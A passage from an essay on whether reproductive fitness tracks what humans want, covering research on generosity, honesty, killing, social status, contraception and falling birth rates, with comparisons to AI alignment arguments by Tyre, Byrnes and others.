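Becoming a parent might make a person more considerate, so surveys taken at one moment can't show which came first. The surveys that followed people over time are more informative. In PsyPost's *Study finds selfish people have fewer children and earn less money*, Kimmo Eriksson, one of the researchers, says that more generous people tended to have larger increases in income and number of children in the following years. He suspects that generous people build stronger relationships, but the data couldn't show whether this was the reason. Religion could also explain the link, since many religions encourage both charity and large families. People who already intend to have children may also become more considerate before their first child is born.

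Of the wants considered so far, kindness may best fit the argument for using fitness as a proxy. People everywhere want it in a partner, there is a plausible account of how it increased fitness in the past, and unselfish people still have more children than selfish people despite contraception. But Brent Simpson, another of the researchers, says it is debatable how unselfish it is to have more children.

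### Being honest and seeming honest

Partner choice rewards a good reputation, which a careful cheat can have as well as an honest person. In the fishing village, a man who cheats every season does better than his honest neighbours if his risk of being caught is below 12 per cent. He can do better still by choosing when to cheat. With nine seasons left after this one, cheating now gains him two baskets and puts 27 at risk, so he does best by cheating whenever his chance of being caught is below 2/27, or about 7 per cent. In the last season he does best by cheating whatever the risk. Selection therefore seems likely to have produced people who want to be trusted, keep their word in public and steal when nobody is around.

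The first of two good replies is that the calculation is hard to do. The man has to judge the risk correctly every time, and a single early mistake loses him more than a dozen successful cheats would gain. If people tend to underestimate their chance of being caught, someone who simply dislikes cheating may do better than someone who calculates. In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, this kind of error makes a built-in taste worthwhile. The dislike would persist even when cheating was safe.

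The economist Robert Frank gave the other reply in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). Emotions are difficult to fake, so people can often tell which of their acquaintances would feel guilty about cheating them. They give the best opportunities, including those where cheating couldn't be detected, to people with a conscience, and a calculating person usually misses out. This works only if people are reasonably good at judging character. Some con artists succeed because that judgment is imperfect, but if people couldn't judge character at all, a conscience would be a disadvantage.

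Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, tested part of this idea. Participants decided whether to help someone and could first check how much helping would cost them. Those who helped without checking were trusted more, and they were in fact more trustworthy, returning more money when someone trusted them with it. But participants were also less likely to check when others could see whether they had. So people know that helping without checking looks good, and some of them do it for that reason.

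To separate the wish to be trustworthy from the wish to be trusted, a researcher has to test people when nobody can tell whether they are lying. *Lies in Disguise* (Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi, 2013) describes an experiment in which people rolled a die in private and reported the result. They received the number they reported in Swiss francs, except that a six paid nothing. Nobody could catch an individual liar, but the researchers could estimate the amount of lying by comparing the reports with the results expected from fair dice. They estimated that about 39 per cent of people were completely honest and about 20 per cent lied as much as possible. Many others lied a little, for example by reporting a four. Someone who cared only about money would have reported a five, so these people may also have wanted to look honest, or to go on feeling honest.

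*Civic Honesty Around the Globe* (2019), by Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, had higher stakes. Research assistants handed in more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets at the counters of banks, hotels, post offices and other places in 40 countries. Each wallet was transparent and held the owner's email address. Employees contacted the owner of 40 per cent of the wallets without money and 51 per cent of those with the equivalent of about $13. In three countries where the team also tried about $94, the rate was higher still. Employees might have worried that the person who handed in the wallet would come back, so the study didn't quite test honesty without witnesses. But if they had been looking for a safe chance to steal, they would have contacted the owner less often when the wallet held money, not more often.

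Arnocky and colleagues cite several studies in which men were more generous when women were watching, while women were often no more generous in front of men. They also cite one in which men gave more online to attractive women raising money for charity, and competed with other men over these donations.

Many people want both to be trustworthy and to be trusted, in proportions that vary a great deal. In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon compares a just man whom everyone believes to be a criminal with a criminal whom everyone believes to be just. Someone who only wanted to be trusted would choose the criminal's life without hesitation. So would someone who only wanted descendants, since the just man is tortured and killed. Many people hesitate, and some say they would choose the just man's life. The experiments suggest that smaller versions of this choice are common. The employee who returns a stranger's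 money gives up a little that could have helped her children, and she may never tell anyone.

### Killing and reproductive success

Chagnon's *Life Histories, Blood Revenge, and Warfare in a Tribal Population* (1988) compared 137 living Yanomamö men who had gone through a purification ritual after taking part in a killing with 243 men who had not. The killers had on average three times as many children, which is a problem for anyone who infers what people want from what increases their reproductive fitness.

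Most of the killers were also older. These are the averages by estimated age:

| Age | Children per killer | Children per other man |
|---|---|---|
| 20–24 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| 25–30 | 1.57 | 0.86 |
| 31–40 | 2.83 | 2.02 |
| Over 40 | 6.99 | 4.19 |

If the two groups had the same mix of ages, their averages would be about 3.5 and 2.1, so killers would have about 1.7 times as many children instead of three times. That is still a large difference, much larger than any in the data on music or intelligence.

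The anthropologist Brian Ferguson objected in 1989 that headmen have several wives and have usually killed, so the figures might reflect the advantages of being a headman. Chagnon replied that killers had more children even when he left the headmen out. Ferguson also pointed out that Chagnon counted only living men, and men who kill are likely to die in revenge. This omission matters, but such deaths would have to be very common to erase the difference. If every killer either lived past 40 and had 7 children or died at about 30 with 1.6, and no other man died young, about half of all killers would have to die young for their average to fall to the other men's 4.2. Chagnon attributed about 30 per cent of all adult male deaths to violence.

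It is harder to show that the killing caused the extra children. Healthy men with many brothers might be more willing to go on raids and more likely to find wives, even if they never killed anyone.

Beckerman, Erickson and colleagues (2009) found the opposite pattern among the Waorani of Ecuador, who may have had the highest homicide rate anthropologists have recorded. For *Life histories, blood revenge, and reproductive success among the Waorani of Ecuador*, they interviewed 121 elders and reconstructed the raiding histories of 95 warriors. The more aggressive warriors had lower reproductive success than the milder ones. Beckerman and colleagues suggest that the timing of revenge may explain why the Waorani differed from the Yanomamö. Yanomamö feuds had quiet periods in which a killer could marry and raise children, but the Waorani left less time between raids.

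If that is right, killing raised fitness among the Yanomamö and lowered it among the Waorani because of how long their enemies waited. Waorani men killed at least as readily as Yanomamö men, and some Yanomamö badly wanted the killing to stop, so inferring wants from fitness would wrongly suggest that Yanomamö men wanted to kill more. Chagnon describes a young man who had trained as a nurse in the territorial capital, where he discovered that police and laws existed. He asked the governor for both, so that his people would no longer have to live in fear of revenge. He had lost many close relatives to violence, and he let everyone know that he would take no part in raids.

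### Conquest and coercion

Conquest can raise fitness far more than a feud does. In *The Genetic Legacy of the Mongols*, Zerjal, Xue and colleagues (2003) found a group of closely related Y chromosomes, which pass from father to son, in about 8 per cent of men across a large part of Asia. They estimated that the group arose in Mongolia about a thousand years ago and attributed its spread to Genghis Khan and his male relatives. Nobody has compared it with DNA from Genghis Khan himself, and later researchers have questioned the attribution. Moulay Ismail, who ruled Morocco from 1672 to 1727, had 1,171 children according to a French diplomat, and many of the mothers were enslaved. Oberzaucher and Grammer (2014) simulated his reproductive life in *The Case of Moulay Ismael* and concluded that the number was possible.

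A defender of fitness as a proxy can reply that the condemnation of killing and rape has an evolutionary explanation too. Killing a rival may raise the killer's fitness, but it lowers the victim's, and anyone could be the next victim. People who joined in punishing killers and rapists would have protected themselves and their relatives. On this view, each person's wants follow their own fitness, so we shouldn't expect the victims to want what raised the conqueror's.

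This explains much condemnation, especially of nearby crimes. It explains less convincingly why people condemn massacres from eight centuries ago, perhaps including some that helped their own ancestors. It also makes fitness a much less attractive guide to what people want, because an observer must first know whose fitness to count.

Even the victim's own fitness can be misleading. Suppose raiders carry off a young woman and force her to marry one of them. If she has six surviving children, as many as she would have had at home, the raid has not changed her reproductive success.

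## Social status

People admire skilled musicians, strong hunters, clever talkers and generous neighbours, so those who wish to be like them may partly want social status. *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies* (von Rueden and Jaeggi, 2016) defines status as relative access to contested resources within a group, particularly the deference or admiration of its members. People gain status through dominance, the ability to harm others, and prestige, the ability to benefit them. Both often depend on size, intelligence, skill or generosity.

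A wish for status can't be the whole appeal of these traits, since some people play the piano with headphones on, when nobody else can hear them. But it would help explain why many people also want others to know about their talents, and why they so often work on talents their friends respect.

Status is also the best candidate for an abstract goal that evolution gave people. A taste for sugar responds to a physical signal on the tongue, but people with high status share no such signal. A general, a chess champion and the most popular girl in a school have status for different reasons, and they don't look, sound or smell alike. If selection could make people want something so abstract, it is less obvious why it didn't make them want descendants.

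### Status and children in 33 societies

Von Rueden and Jaeggi combined 288 results from 46 studies of men in non-industrial societies. They counted physical formidability, hunting ability, wealth and political influence as signs of status. The average correlation between status and reproductive success was 0.19, with a plausible range from 0.09 to 0.31.

The study also tested whether status mattered less before farming, since many nomadic foragers make decisions by consensus and own little. If high status brought these men few extra children, selection for status-seeking would have been weak for most of human history. The correlation between men's status and reproductive success was 0.18 among foragers, 0.17 among people who grow crops in garden plots, 0.18 among farmers with ploughs and draught animals, and 0.29 among herders. The figure for herders comes from only 15 results and doesn't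 differ reliably from the others. Living foragers may also be more egalitarian than ancient ones because they are confined to poor land, in which case the link was probably stronger in the past.

The correlation varied with the measure of reproductive success and with whether men could have several wives. Positive numbers in this table mean that higher status was associated with a better outcome.

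| Measure of reproductive success | Societies with polygyny | Monogamous societies |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving children | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Children born | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Mating success, such as number of wives | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Wife's quality, such as her age or productivity | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Children's survival | 0.08 | 0.01 |

High-status men had more surviving children mainly because they fathered more, and much less because fewer of their children died. Von Rueden and Jaeggi conclude that men's status-seeking evolved more for gaining mates than for raising children, although they acknowledge that many children die of causes no father can prevent. Research among the Tsimane' of Bolivia suggests that status can help with both. High-status Tsimane' men had more affairs, but they also had more children within their marriages, and fewer of those children died. According to UC Santa Barbara,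 the anthropologists who studied them concluded that status helped mostly by letting a man marry a younger wife and recruit allies.

Knowing whether a man's status came from strength, hunting, wealth or influence did not improve the predictions. The averages for the four differ by about 0.001, but the evidence doesn't show that they are that similar. Von Rueden and Jaeggi averaged many statistical models, and any model that ignored the kind of status counted as finding no difference.

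Status matters far more for other male primates. The figure for the link between their rank and mating success was 0.80. The abstract calls this a correlation, but the results section reports it on a transformed scale, where 0.80 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.66. Both values are several times the human figure. Von Rueden and Jaeggi suggest that the link is weaker in humans because they are better at forming coalitions against bullies, depend on one another more for food, and give females more choice.

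All 288 results concern men, and they measure men's status rather than their desire for it. Status is relative, so when one man rises, others fall. A correlation of 0.19 within a society therefore doesn't mean that everyone would have more children if they all tried harder to get ahead. If all the men in a village spent twice as long competing for influence, the village would still have one headman and would probably produce less food.

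### Potential conceptions in Quebec

By the late twentieth century, status no longer seemed to bring men in rich countries more children. In 1986 Daniel Vining pointed out that prominent men in Japan and the United States had no more children than other people born at the same time. He called this "the central theoretical problem of human sociobiology".

Pérusse (1993), in *Cultural and reproductive success in industrial societies*, replied that contraception and monogamy were hiding the link. He surveyed men in Quebec and compared the children they actually had with an estimate of how many they would have conceived without contraception. Kanazawa (2003), in *Can Evolutionary Psychology Explain Reproductive Behavior in the Contemporary United States?*, gives the formula:

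potential conceptions = Σ [1 − (1 − p)^kᵢ]

Here p is the chance that having sex once leads to conception, kᵢ is the number of times the man had sex with partner i in a given period, and the sum runs over all his partners. Each partner adds the probability that she would have conceived at least once. Suppose p is 0.03 and a man has sex 100 times. If he has one partner, the estimate is 0.95. If he has four partners and has sex 25 times with each, it is 2.13. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the number of partners.

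After Pérusse controlled for age, the correlation between men's status and their number of children was 0.00. The correlation between status and potential conceptions was 0.16 overall and 0.63 among unmarried men in their thirties. Pérusse writes in the abstract that status accounts for "as much as 62%" of the variance in potential fertility. That would require a correlation of about 0.79, so it can't describe the men as a whole, for whom status explained less than 3 per cent of the variance.

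The abstract also calls the sample representative, but according to Kanazawa it consisted of acquaintances of students at two universities. It included 433 people, and some of the groups Pérusse analysed had as few as 8 or 14. The formula also assumes that people would have had the same sex lives without contraception. But many women would be much less willing to have casual sex if they might get pregnant, and casual partners contribute a lot to a high score.

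Kanazawa repeated the comparison with a large, representative American survey. Men with higher incomes reported more partners and more frequent sex, and were more likely to have married. Among unmarried women, income made no difference to the number of partners, and women with higher incomes were less likely to have married. The effects on men were small. Among unmarried men, each additional standard deviation of income was associated with 0.09 standard deviations more partners over five years. The correlation between men's income and their number of children was −0.02.

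### Income and children in official records

Newer studies use tax and population registers, which cover far more people and don't depend on what men say about their sex lives. They also follow people long enough to avoid counting children too early.

Kolk (2022), in *The relationship between life-course accumulated income and childbearing*, added up the yearly incomes of Swedes born between 1940 and 1970, starting in young adulthood. Men with the lowest total incomes by age 50 had fewer than 1.5 children on average, while men with higher incomes had well over 2. This held for men born in 1940, 1950 and 1960. Women with higher incomes had fewer children if they were born in 1940 but generally had more if they were born in 1960, although the number fell slightly at the very top.

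Kolk's figures for disposable income include child allowances and parental leave payments, so having children directly raises some women's incomes. But the change also appears in earnings from work, which exclude these benefits. By age 42, Swedish women born in 1970 who had two children had earned more than childless women, despite spending over two years on leave on average.

*Higher incomes are increasingly associated with higher fertility* (van Wijk, 2024) uses data from the Netherlands and measures income two years before each birth, so the birth can't have affected it. In 2008, men in the top fifth of incomes were 2.38 times as likely as men in the bottom fifth to have a first child that year, and by 2022 this ratio had risen to 3.11. For women, it rose from 1.63 to 2.44. Income made little difference to whether people had a third child. Some of the gap may be due to timing, since van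 Wijk couldn't tell whether people with low incomes were having children later or not at all.

*Positive effects of his and her income on first births* (Gil-Hernández, Vignoli and colleagues, 2026) used twenty years of tax records from Tuscany and found that higher incomes made a first birth more likely for both sexes. Married couples in which both partners earned a lot were the most likely to become parents. Italy's weaker family policies and more traditional gender roles might have been expected to produce the opposite result for women.

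The results for education, another common sign of status, are more mixed for women. In the Nordic countries, Jalovaara, Neyer and colleagues (2019) report that better-educated men still have more children, while better-educated women no longer have fewer, except in Finland. *Salaries, degrees, and babies* reports that in Japan, men with degrees were more likely to have children in all but the oldest group studied. Women with degrees were less likely to have children if born between 1956 and 1970, but not if born between 1971 and 1975.

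Among men in these countries, status is now linked to how many children they have. In N-IUSSP's *Income and fertility*, Kolk speculates that the positive link with income will spread to more of the world. But income isn't the same as status, since a well-paid plumber may be less admired than a poor poet. Much of the link also comes from childlessness among people at the bottom. In Finland, 37 per cent of men with the least education were childless, compared with 28 per cent of all men, according to *Evidence from Finland and Sweden on the relationship between early-life diseases*. Poor health may be part of the reason, as with the Swedish men who scored low on intelligence tests.

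Among Swedish women, the relation between income and number of children went from negative to positive in twenty years. Selection can't have changed what women want in so short a time. The relation changed because it had become easier to combine a job with children. This is a problem for inferring wants from fitness, because family size alone would suggest a change from wanting low incomes, among women born in 1940, to wanting high incomes among their daughters.

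### Tyre's argument

Alignment researchers sometimes explain people's indifference to inclusive fitness by saying that evolution could only make people want things close to what the senses detect, such as sweetness or smooth skin. On this view, evolution could not make people want inclusive fitness itself because nobody had the concept until the twentieth century.

In *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*, Eli Tyre offers status as a counterexample. People pursue prestige through decades-long careers that none of their distant ancestors could have had. They recognise it in money, technical skill, citation counts or military success. They even work for a good reputation on internet forums where nobody sees anyone's face. Tyre says he can't list any sensory features that people want whether or not they bring prestige.

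He contrasts this with sexual attraction. A man attracted to a woman's figure and skin, which were signs of fertility and health, doesn't find her less attractive when he learns that she is infertile. But someone who wants a medal may well lose interest on learning that anyone can buy one online.

These examples differ because infertility breaks the link between attraction and fitness, while the fake medal breaks the link between an object and status. A closer comparison to infertility would be a case where status no longer leads to descendants. People still seek status in such cases, just as they still feel attraction despite infertility. A Catholic cardinal, for example, may have spent forty years rising through the Church after promising never to marry. So Tyre's argument suggests that people want status more than they want its outward signs, but not that they want status in order to have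 descendants.

Tyre later called the post badly written and said it deserved the criticism it got. In his restatement, he says that evolution failed to align humans with inclusive fitness, and that his argument doesn't show that alignment is easy. He claims only that evolution can, at least sometimes, make an abstract concept into a long-term goal and have the creature use its own intelligence to work out what the concept means in new surroundings. If so, the claim that evolution can only install sensory cues is at best an incomplete explanation of why people don't pursue fitness. Tyre suggests other explanations in a footnote to his original post. Wanting status may have led to more descendants than wanting fitness would have, or a desire for status may have been easier to build into a brain.

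### A drive to be liked

Alignment researcher Steven Byrnes thinks that genes give people an innate drive to be liked or admired, which is simpler than a desire for status. This drive is most active when someone else, especially a friend or an idol, feels good while thinking about or dealing with them. It starts with people who are physically present, and general learning then extends it to similar situations, such as praise from strangers online. Byrnes thinks this works because a brain represents "I am happy" and "you are happy" in overlapping ways. No similar overlap would help genes specify inclusive fitness as a goal, because people can't observe their own inclusive fitness while they are alive.

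Byrnes illustrates this with a boy called Bob, who wants to sit at the popular table at lunch and dreams at dinner of being a film star. Bob can plan carefully for both without any idea, even an unspoken one, that they have something in common, just as a caveman could plan to hunt meat and gather vegetables without a concept of eating. An outsider sees that both ambitions would bring Bob status, but Bob may not connect them.

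Tyre replied that people pursue prestige in so many forms that they probably do have an implicit concept of it, connected to their ability to plan. That is possible, but Byrnes can explain the same variety by the fact that all these forms lead people to expect admiration. His account seems more plausible because it requires the genes to encode less. It is also consistent with much of Tyre's restated claim, since wanting other people's good opinion is already quite different from a taste for sugar, and people plan for years to satisfy it.

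### Whether "status" names one thing

Tyre himself also worried that people might pursue all sorts of things for all sorts of reasons, and that observers might then call whatever they pursue "status". One commenter built on this, objecting that if human genes had led people to seek something slightly different, we would have called that status instead. The commenter added that grooming is a sign of status in some primates, but that learning this had not led them to seek out being groomed.

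Inclusive fitness doesn't have this problem, because biologists defined it without asking what people want, so it is easy to see when people fail to pursue it. Status is vaguer. Another commenter mentions people who put great effort into video-game characters or into following Taylor Swift, with little benefit to themselves. If the pursuit of status includes both seeking it and attaching oneself to people who have it, nearly any hobby will qualify.

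The concept of status can also be too flexible to predict anything. If a man spends the evening with his friends, it can explain this as strengthening his position among them, and if he works late, as seeking a promotion. One commenter counters that the concept still predicts he will do one of the few things that raise his status and avoid the many that lower it. This prediction is weak, because a man who wanted friends or money would do much the same things.

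The most useful criticism distinguishes four things that Tyre's examples combine: wants that depend on beliefs about the world as well as on the senses, long-term planning, a single purpose pursued across every part of life, and a goal that matches something one can define without looking at what people pursue. Tyre has good evidence of the first two, but people also show both when they plan to have children. He has much less evidence that status is a single purpose or a precisely defined goal, which Yudkowsky's *Thou Art Godshatter* says human motives lack. Most people seem to have several wants related to status. For example, a scientist may care a great deal what her colleagues think and not at all whether her neighbours envy her car.

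### How to decide between them

The best test of Byrnes's account would separate feeling admired from having a higher position among other people. Byrnes mentions that everyone might become addicted to flattering digital friends. Suppose people could choose between an hour of warm praise from a chatbot, which they know nobody else will ever hear, and an hour of dull committee work that raises their standing at the office. If they want status itself, they should soon tire of the chatbot, but if they want to feel admired, many should keep going back even as their standing at work declines. Some people would surely do each, so the test should measure the proportions and how they change after months of use.

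A poet's wish for fame after death is weak evidence, even though she won't be alive to enjoy being admired. She can enjoy imagining her future readers now, and Byrnes's drive could respond to that.

To test whether people are stretching the definition of status to fit whatever behavior they see, researchers would have to define it before looking at anyone's choices. They could ask the members of an office or a school whom they defer to and admire, work out which activities raise a person's standing, and then predict how individuals will spend their free time. Status would help explain those choices only if the predictions were more accurate than ones based only on friendship, money and enjoyment.

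Whether status-seeking is a single goal depends on how willingly people trade one kind of status for another. Someone who wanted only status would give up a respected position in physics for a more admired one in television. Many physicists would refuse, but some of them would refuse because they love physics. A better test is to ask physicists who no longer enjoy the work and stay for the respect. If they would still rather impress a dozen physicists than a million viewers, they want the good opinion of particular people, and a general measure of status would miss most of what they care about.

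## Sex, contraception and falling birth rates

Sexual desire used to lead to children more directly than any other want. A skilled hunter might or might not have had a bigger family than his neighbour, but hardly anyone became a parent without having sex. Contraception lets people have sex without having children, so sexual desire has become the standard example of a want that no longer tracks fitness.

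An animal that wants sex and has it will usually have offspring, and an urge to feed and protect small, helpless creatures will keep some of those offspring alive. For as long as this was also true of people, a separate wish for many descendants would have done little to increase the number they had.

Suppose a couple has a 3 per cent chance of conceiving each time they have sex, and they have sex 100 times in a year. The chance that they conceive at least once is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. A contraceptive that prevents 99 in every 100 conceptions lowers that chance to about 3 per cent without changing the attraction, pleasure and closeness that make them want sex.

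Contraception is a very large test of whether a desire lasts after it stops contributing to fitness. People who use contraception generally still want sex, and they can't be mistaken about the consequences, since they use it to prevent conception.

Non-caloric sweeteners separate sweetness from energy, much as contraception separates sex from reproduction. Sweetness used to come with energy, in ripe fruit or honey, but a diet cola is sweet and has almost no energy, and people often buy it for that reason.

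Sweeteners and contraceptives preserve a familiar pleasure but remove the calories or pregnancy that used to follow it. Exaggerated stimuli, by contrast, are stronger versions of a cue than an animal's ancestors ever encountered. The biologist Niko Tinbergen found that an oystercatcher will try to sit on a giant artificial egg rather than its own. Preferring big eggs did no harm when no oystercatcher could lay one that size. Pornography and sweets with far more sugar than any fruit are plausible human examples.

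A reader of *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, an essay by the pseudonymous science blogger Dynomight, thinks people resist such substitutes better than birds do, at least for the things that matter most to them. Most people would happily eat sweets without calories, but they would be appalled by the idea of a pill that gave them the joys of parenthood without a child. The reader says the same of friendship, which is less convincing, because Dynomight suspects that television already replaces some of the company people used to seek. The claim seems right about children, and if so, birth rates now depend heavily on how many children people want and whether they can have them.

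### Birth rates in 2025 and 2026

The usual measure is the total fertility rate, which is the number of children a woman would have in her lifetime if, at each age, she had them at this year's rate for women of that age. *Startling Math of TFR* (2026), a briefing from the bank MUFG, puts the replacement level at 2.1. This is the rate that keeps a population the same size without migration. It is above two because slightly more boys than girls are born and some girls die before they can have children. With 105 newborn boys for every 100 girls, women need 2.05 children each to have an average of one daughter. If 98 per cent of daughters survive to childbearing age, the figure rises to about 2.1.

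The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts the world's fertility rate at 2.25 births per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990. It may now be below replacement level, according to an August 2026 paper by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, described in Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time*. The two economists put the replacement level for the whole world at about 2.20, higher than in rich countries because more children die in poor ones. The UN expected a rate of 2.23 for 2026, but they think this misses recent falls in countries such as Egypt, Mexico and the Philippines, and that the true figure is at most 2.19.

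A difference of 0.01 is much too small to settle the matter. Many births are never officially recorded. *Human Extinction* (2025) cites an estimate that civil registration across 194 countries captures only 77 per cent of births.

The table combines UN figures for 2026, reported by MUFG and La Nouvelle Tribune's *Fécondité mondiale* (2026), with 2025 figures from Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick. Singapore's rate comes from its deputy prime minister, quoted in Aris's *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (2026).

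| Place | Year | Births per woman | Who produced the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 2026 | 2.27 | United Nations |
| Indonesia | 2026 | 2.08 | United Nations |
| India | 2026 | 1.93 | United Nations |
| Mexico | 2025 | 1.51 | Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick |
| Iran | 2025 | 1.35 | Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick |
| Colombia | 2025 | 1.01 | Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick |
| Singapore | 2025 | 0.87 | Government of Singapore |
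| Thailand | 2025 | 0.87 | Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick |
| South Korea | 2026 | 0.76 | United Nations |
| Hong Kong | 2026 | 0.75 | United Nations |

The UN's figures can be out of date. South Korea's fertility rate has risen for two years in a row, to about 0.8 children per woman, according to Aris. Rates are below 2.1 in 136 countries and territories, up from four in 1950. The main exception is sub-Saharan Africa, where women have nearly four children on average.

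The total fertility rate can also fall temporarily when women have children later. If women start having their two children at 35 instead of 25, the rate drops during the change, even though each woman still has two. To avoid this problem, Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, look at how many children women born in the same years have over their lifetimes. Where that number has become low, it has not recovered. More women have no children, and mothers have fewer.

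The yearly rates have sometimes recovered, but usually not for long. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) counts 55 countries and territories where the rate had dropped below 1.5 by 2006. The rate later rose by at least 0.2 in 40 of them, largely because women were no longer postponing births as quickly. In 32 of those 40, it has since fallen back below 1.5.

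### Wanting fewer children

*State of world population 2025* (2025), by the United Nations' population agency, UNFPA, argues that the real crisis is that people can't make their own choices about having children. It draws on a survey of 14,000 adults in 14 countries that together have 37 per cent of the world's population. According to the People's Archive of Rural India's *State of World Population 2025* (2025), people most often wanted two children. About 11 per cent of adults of reproductive age expected to have fewer children than they wanted, and 7 per cent expected to have more.

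These figures give a rough estimate of how much of the decline comes from unfulfilled wishes. If the 11% who expect too few children fell short by one each, and the 7% who expect too many had one extra each, the average shortfall would be 0.04 children per person. If those expecting too few fell short by two each instead, it would be only 0.15. The world's birth rate has fallen by nearly three children per woman, from about 5 in 1950 to a little above 2.

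So most of the long decline must come from people wanting fewer children or being better able to avoid unwanted ones. The survey can't separate the two because it doesn't show how many of the five children a typical woman had in 1950 were wanted. UN News (2025) attributes the slump to social and economic pressures, not to young people rejecting parenthood. Most young people do want children, but the survey figures don't support blaming the whole decline on obstacles to having them.

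Obstacles probably matter more where birth rates are lowest. If South Koreans wanted two children each on average, a rate of 0.76 would leave them more than one child short. Having the children they wanted could then raise the rate almost to replacement. The survey's totals also combine very different countries and record people's expectations, which may be too optimistic.

The number of children people say they want may already reflect what they think they can afford. In the UNFPA survey, 39 per cent named economic barriers, more than named any other kind. But Singapore is rich, and its birth rate still fell from 1.24 to 0.87 in a decade. It has now committed nearly S$7 billion to marriage and parenthood incentives this financial year. The payments may be small compared with the cost of raising a child, or money may not be the main obstacle. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick conjecture that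 modern life makes it hard to have a third child and easy to have none.

Contraception hasn't ended unplanned births either. GMA News reports that nearly a third of women in the survey had had an unintended pregnancy, and that 23 per cent of respondents had wanted a child when they couldn't have one. The campaign group Population Connection complains in *The “real fertility crisis”?* that press coverage concentrated on people with too few children and neglected the unintended pregnancies.

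Part of the fall in births doesn't affect reproductive success, which counts surviving children. Aitken (2024) notes in *Population decline* that parents no longer need many births to make up for infant deaths. Suppose a woman had five children and lost one or two, and her granddaughter has two who both survive. Births have fallen by three, but surviving children by only one or two.

In *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) tested whether having fewer children could raise fitness by helping those children do well enough to leave more descendants. They followed the descendants of 14,000 people in Sweden born between 1915 and 1929, as Collins explains in *Socioeconomic status versus fitness*. Having fewer children improved the descendants' social position but reduced their number. A Swede who has one child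 and sends her to a good university may get what he hoped for and still have fewer descendants than a neighbour with four children.

### Eight billion people

Some writers think it is absurd to call this a failure of evolution, given how many humans there are. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, measures evolutionary success by the number of copies of the genes that define a species. He estimates that humans score more than 10,000 times as high as a typical species of great ape. He says that forms of the condom have existed for at least 5,000 years and that contraception hardly affects this score. Sexual desire is one of several drives that lead to children, and each can fail to do so in many people while the population keeps growing.

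Cannell adds that if intelligence often led species to stop reproducing, we might find ruins left by clever dinosaurs or elephants. The lack of ruins is weak evidence against this, because a simpler explanation is that dinosaurs and elephants never built cities.

Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, suggested in 2023 that humans are well aligned with natural selection if it is defined broadly as favouring whatever tends to exist, including ideas, tools and rocks at the bottoms of mountains as well as genes. People don't have fifty children each, but humanity has a reasonable chance of spreading to other galaxies and lasting a very long time. She finds this surprising because the urges that drive people evolved for life 200,000 years ago.

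Readers of both arguments objected that natural selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, which isn't the same as favouring a large or long-lived population. Suppose a population exactly replaces itself, and a new gene gives its carriers 10 per cent more children than non-carriers. As the gene spreads, it also makes life harder for everyone, and once everyone has it, this harm reduces the number of children each has by 20 per cent. The gene will still spread to everyone, because carriers always have more children than non-carriers. After that, each generation will be 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88 times the size of the one before.

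Success in numbers or survival doesn't show what people are aiming at, even if Cannell and Grace are free to define success that way. A farmer who becomes rich because there is oil under his field may never have cared about money. The human population grew largely because farming fed more people and because sanitation and medicine kept more children alive. People wanted to eat, and they wanted the children they already had to live, but they could want both without caring how many descendants they had.

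Survival is even weaker evidence that humans want reproductive fitness. As one of Grace's readers pointed out, surviving and settling the galaxy would help with almost any goal. A civilisation that cared only about composing music would also want to avoid extinction and would benefit from having more planets.

Past population growth is also a poor guide to what people will do under new conditions. Much of it happened among people without cheap and reliable contraception, so those who wanted sex but no more children often had more anyway.

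Humans look more successful by population size than by birth rate. The population is enormous and will probably keep growing for decades even if the birth rate stays below replacement, because large generations born earlier are still having children and older people are living longer. IISD's *Global population to peak this century* reports the UN's projection that the population will peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, while Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect a peak of about 9 billion around 2056. By Cannell's measure, humans could therefore set new records every year for at least another thirty years while having too few children to maintain their numbers. Over a longer period, low birth rates can greatly reduce a population. Thompson's *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think* reports an estimate that Thailand would shrink from 63 million people to 2 million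 if it kept a rate of 0.8 children per woman for 200 years without immigration.

The result is different again for individuals. Most parents of two in a rich country could have raised a third child, and a man could have had hundreds through sperm donation. Almost everyone does badly compared with what is possible, but well compared with a world Dynomight asks readers to imagine, in which people invented birth control and then stopped having babies.

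An individual's present circumstances matter most when judging whether fitness is a good proxy for what people want, because wants belong to individuals. For example, a large human population, now about eight billion, doesn't make a couple who can't conceive any less disappointed.

### Selection for wanting children

Contraception may have changed what selection favours. When sex usually led to children, people who badly wanted a large family and people who didn't care might both have had six. Now people who want a large family can still have six, while those who don't care can have one. If that difference is partly heritable, later generations should contain more people who want children for their own sake.

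In *What if fertility decline is not permanent?*, Burger and DeLong (2016) argue that demographers shouldn't assume low birth rates will last, because genes partly influence how many children people have. Collins and Page (2018) estimate the effect in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*. They report that the heritability of family size was near zero in populations before birth rates fell, and usually between 0.2 and 0.4 afterwards. One study they cite found heritabilities between 0.24 and 0.76 for the number of children people wanted, expected or considered ideal.

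Their model replaces the UN's assumption that birth rates settle around a long-term average. Over a whole generation, it amounts to

new birth rate = f + h²(θ − f)

Here f is the present birth rate, h² is heritability, and θ is the average size of the family that children come from. θ is larger than f because big families contain more children. If one woman has one child and another has three, the average per woman is 2. Three of the four children come from a family of three, so the average per child is (1 + 3 + 3 + 3)/4 = 2.5.

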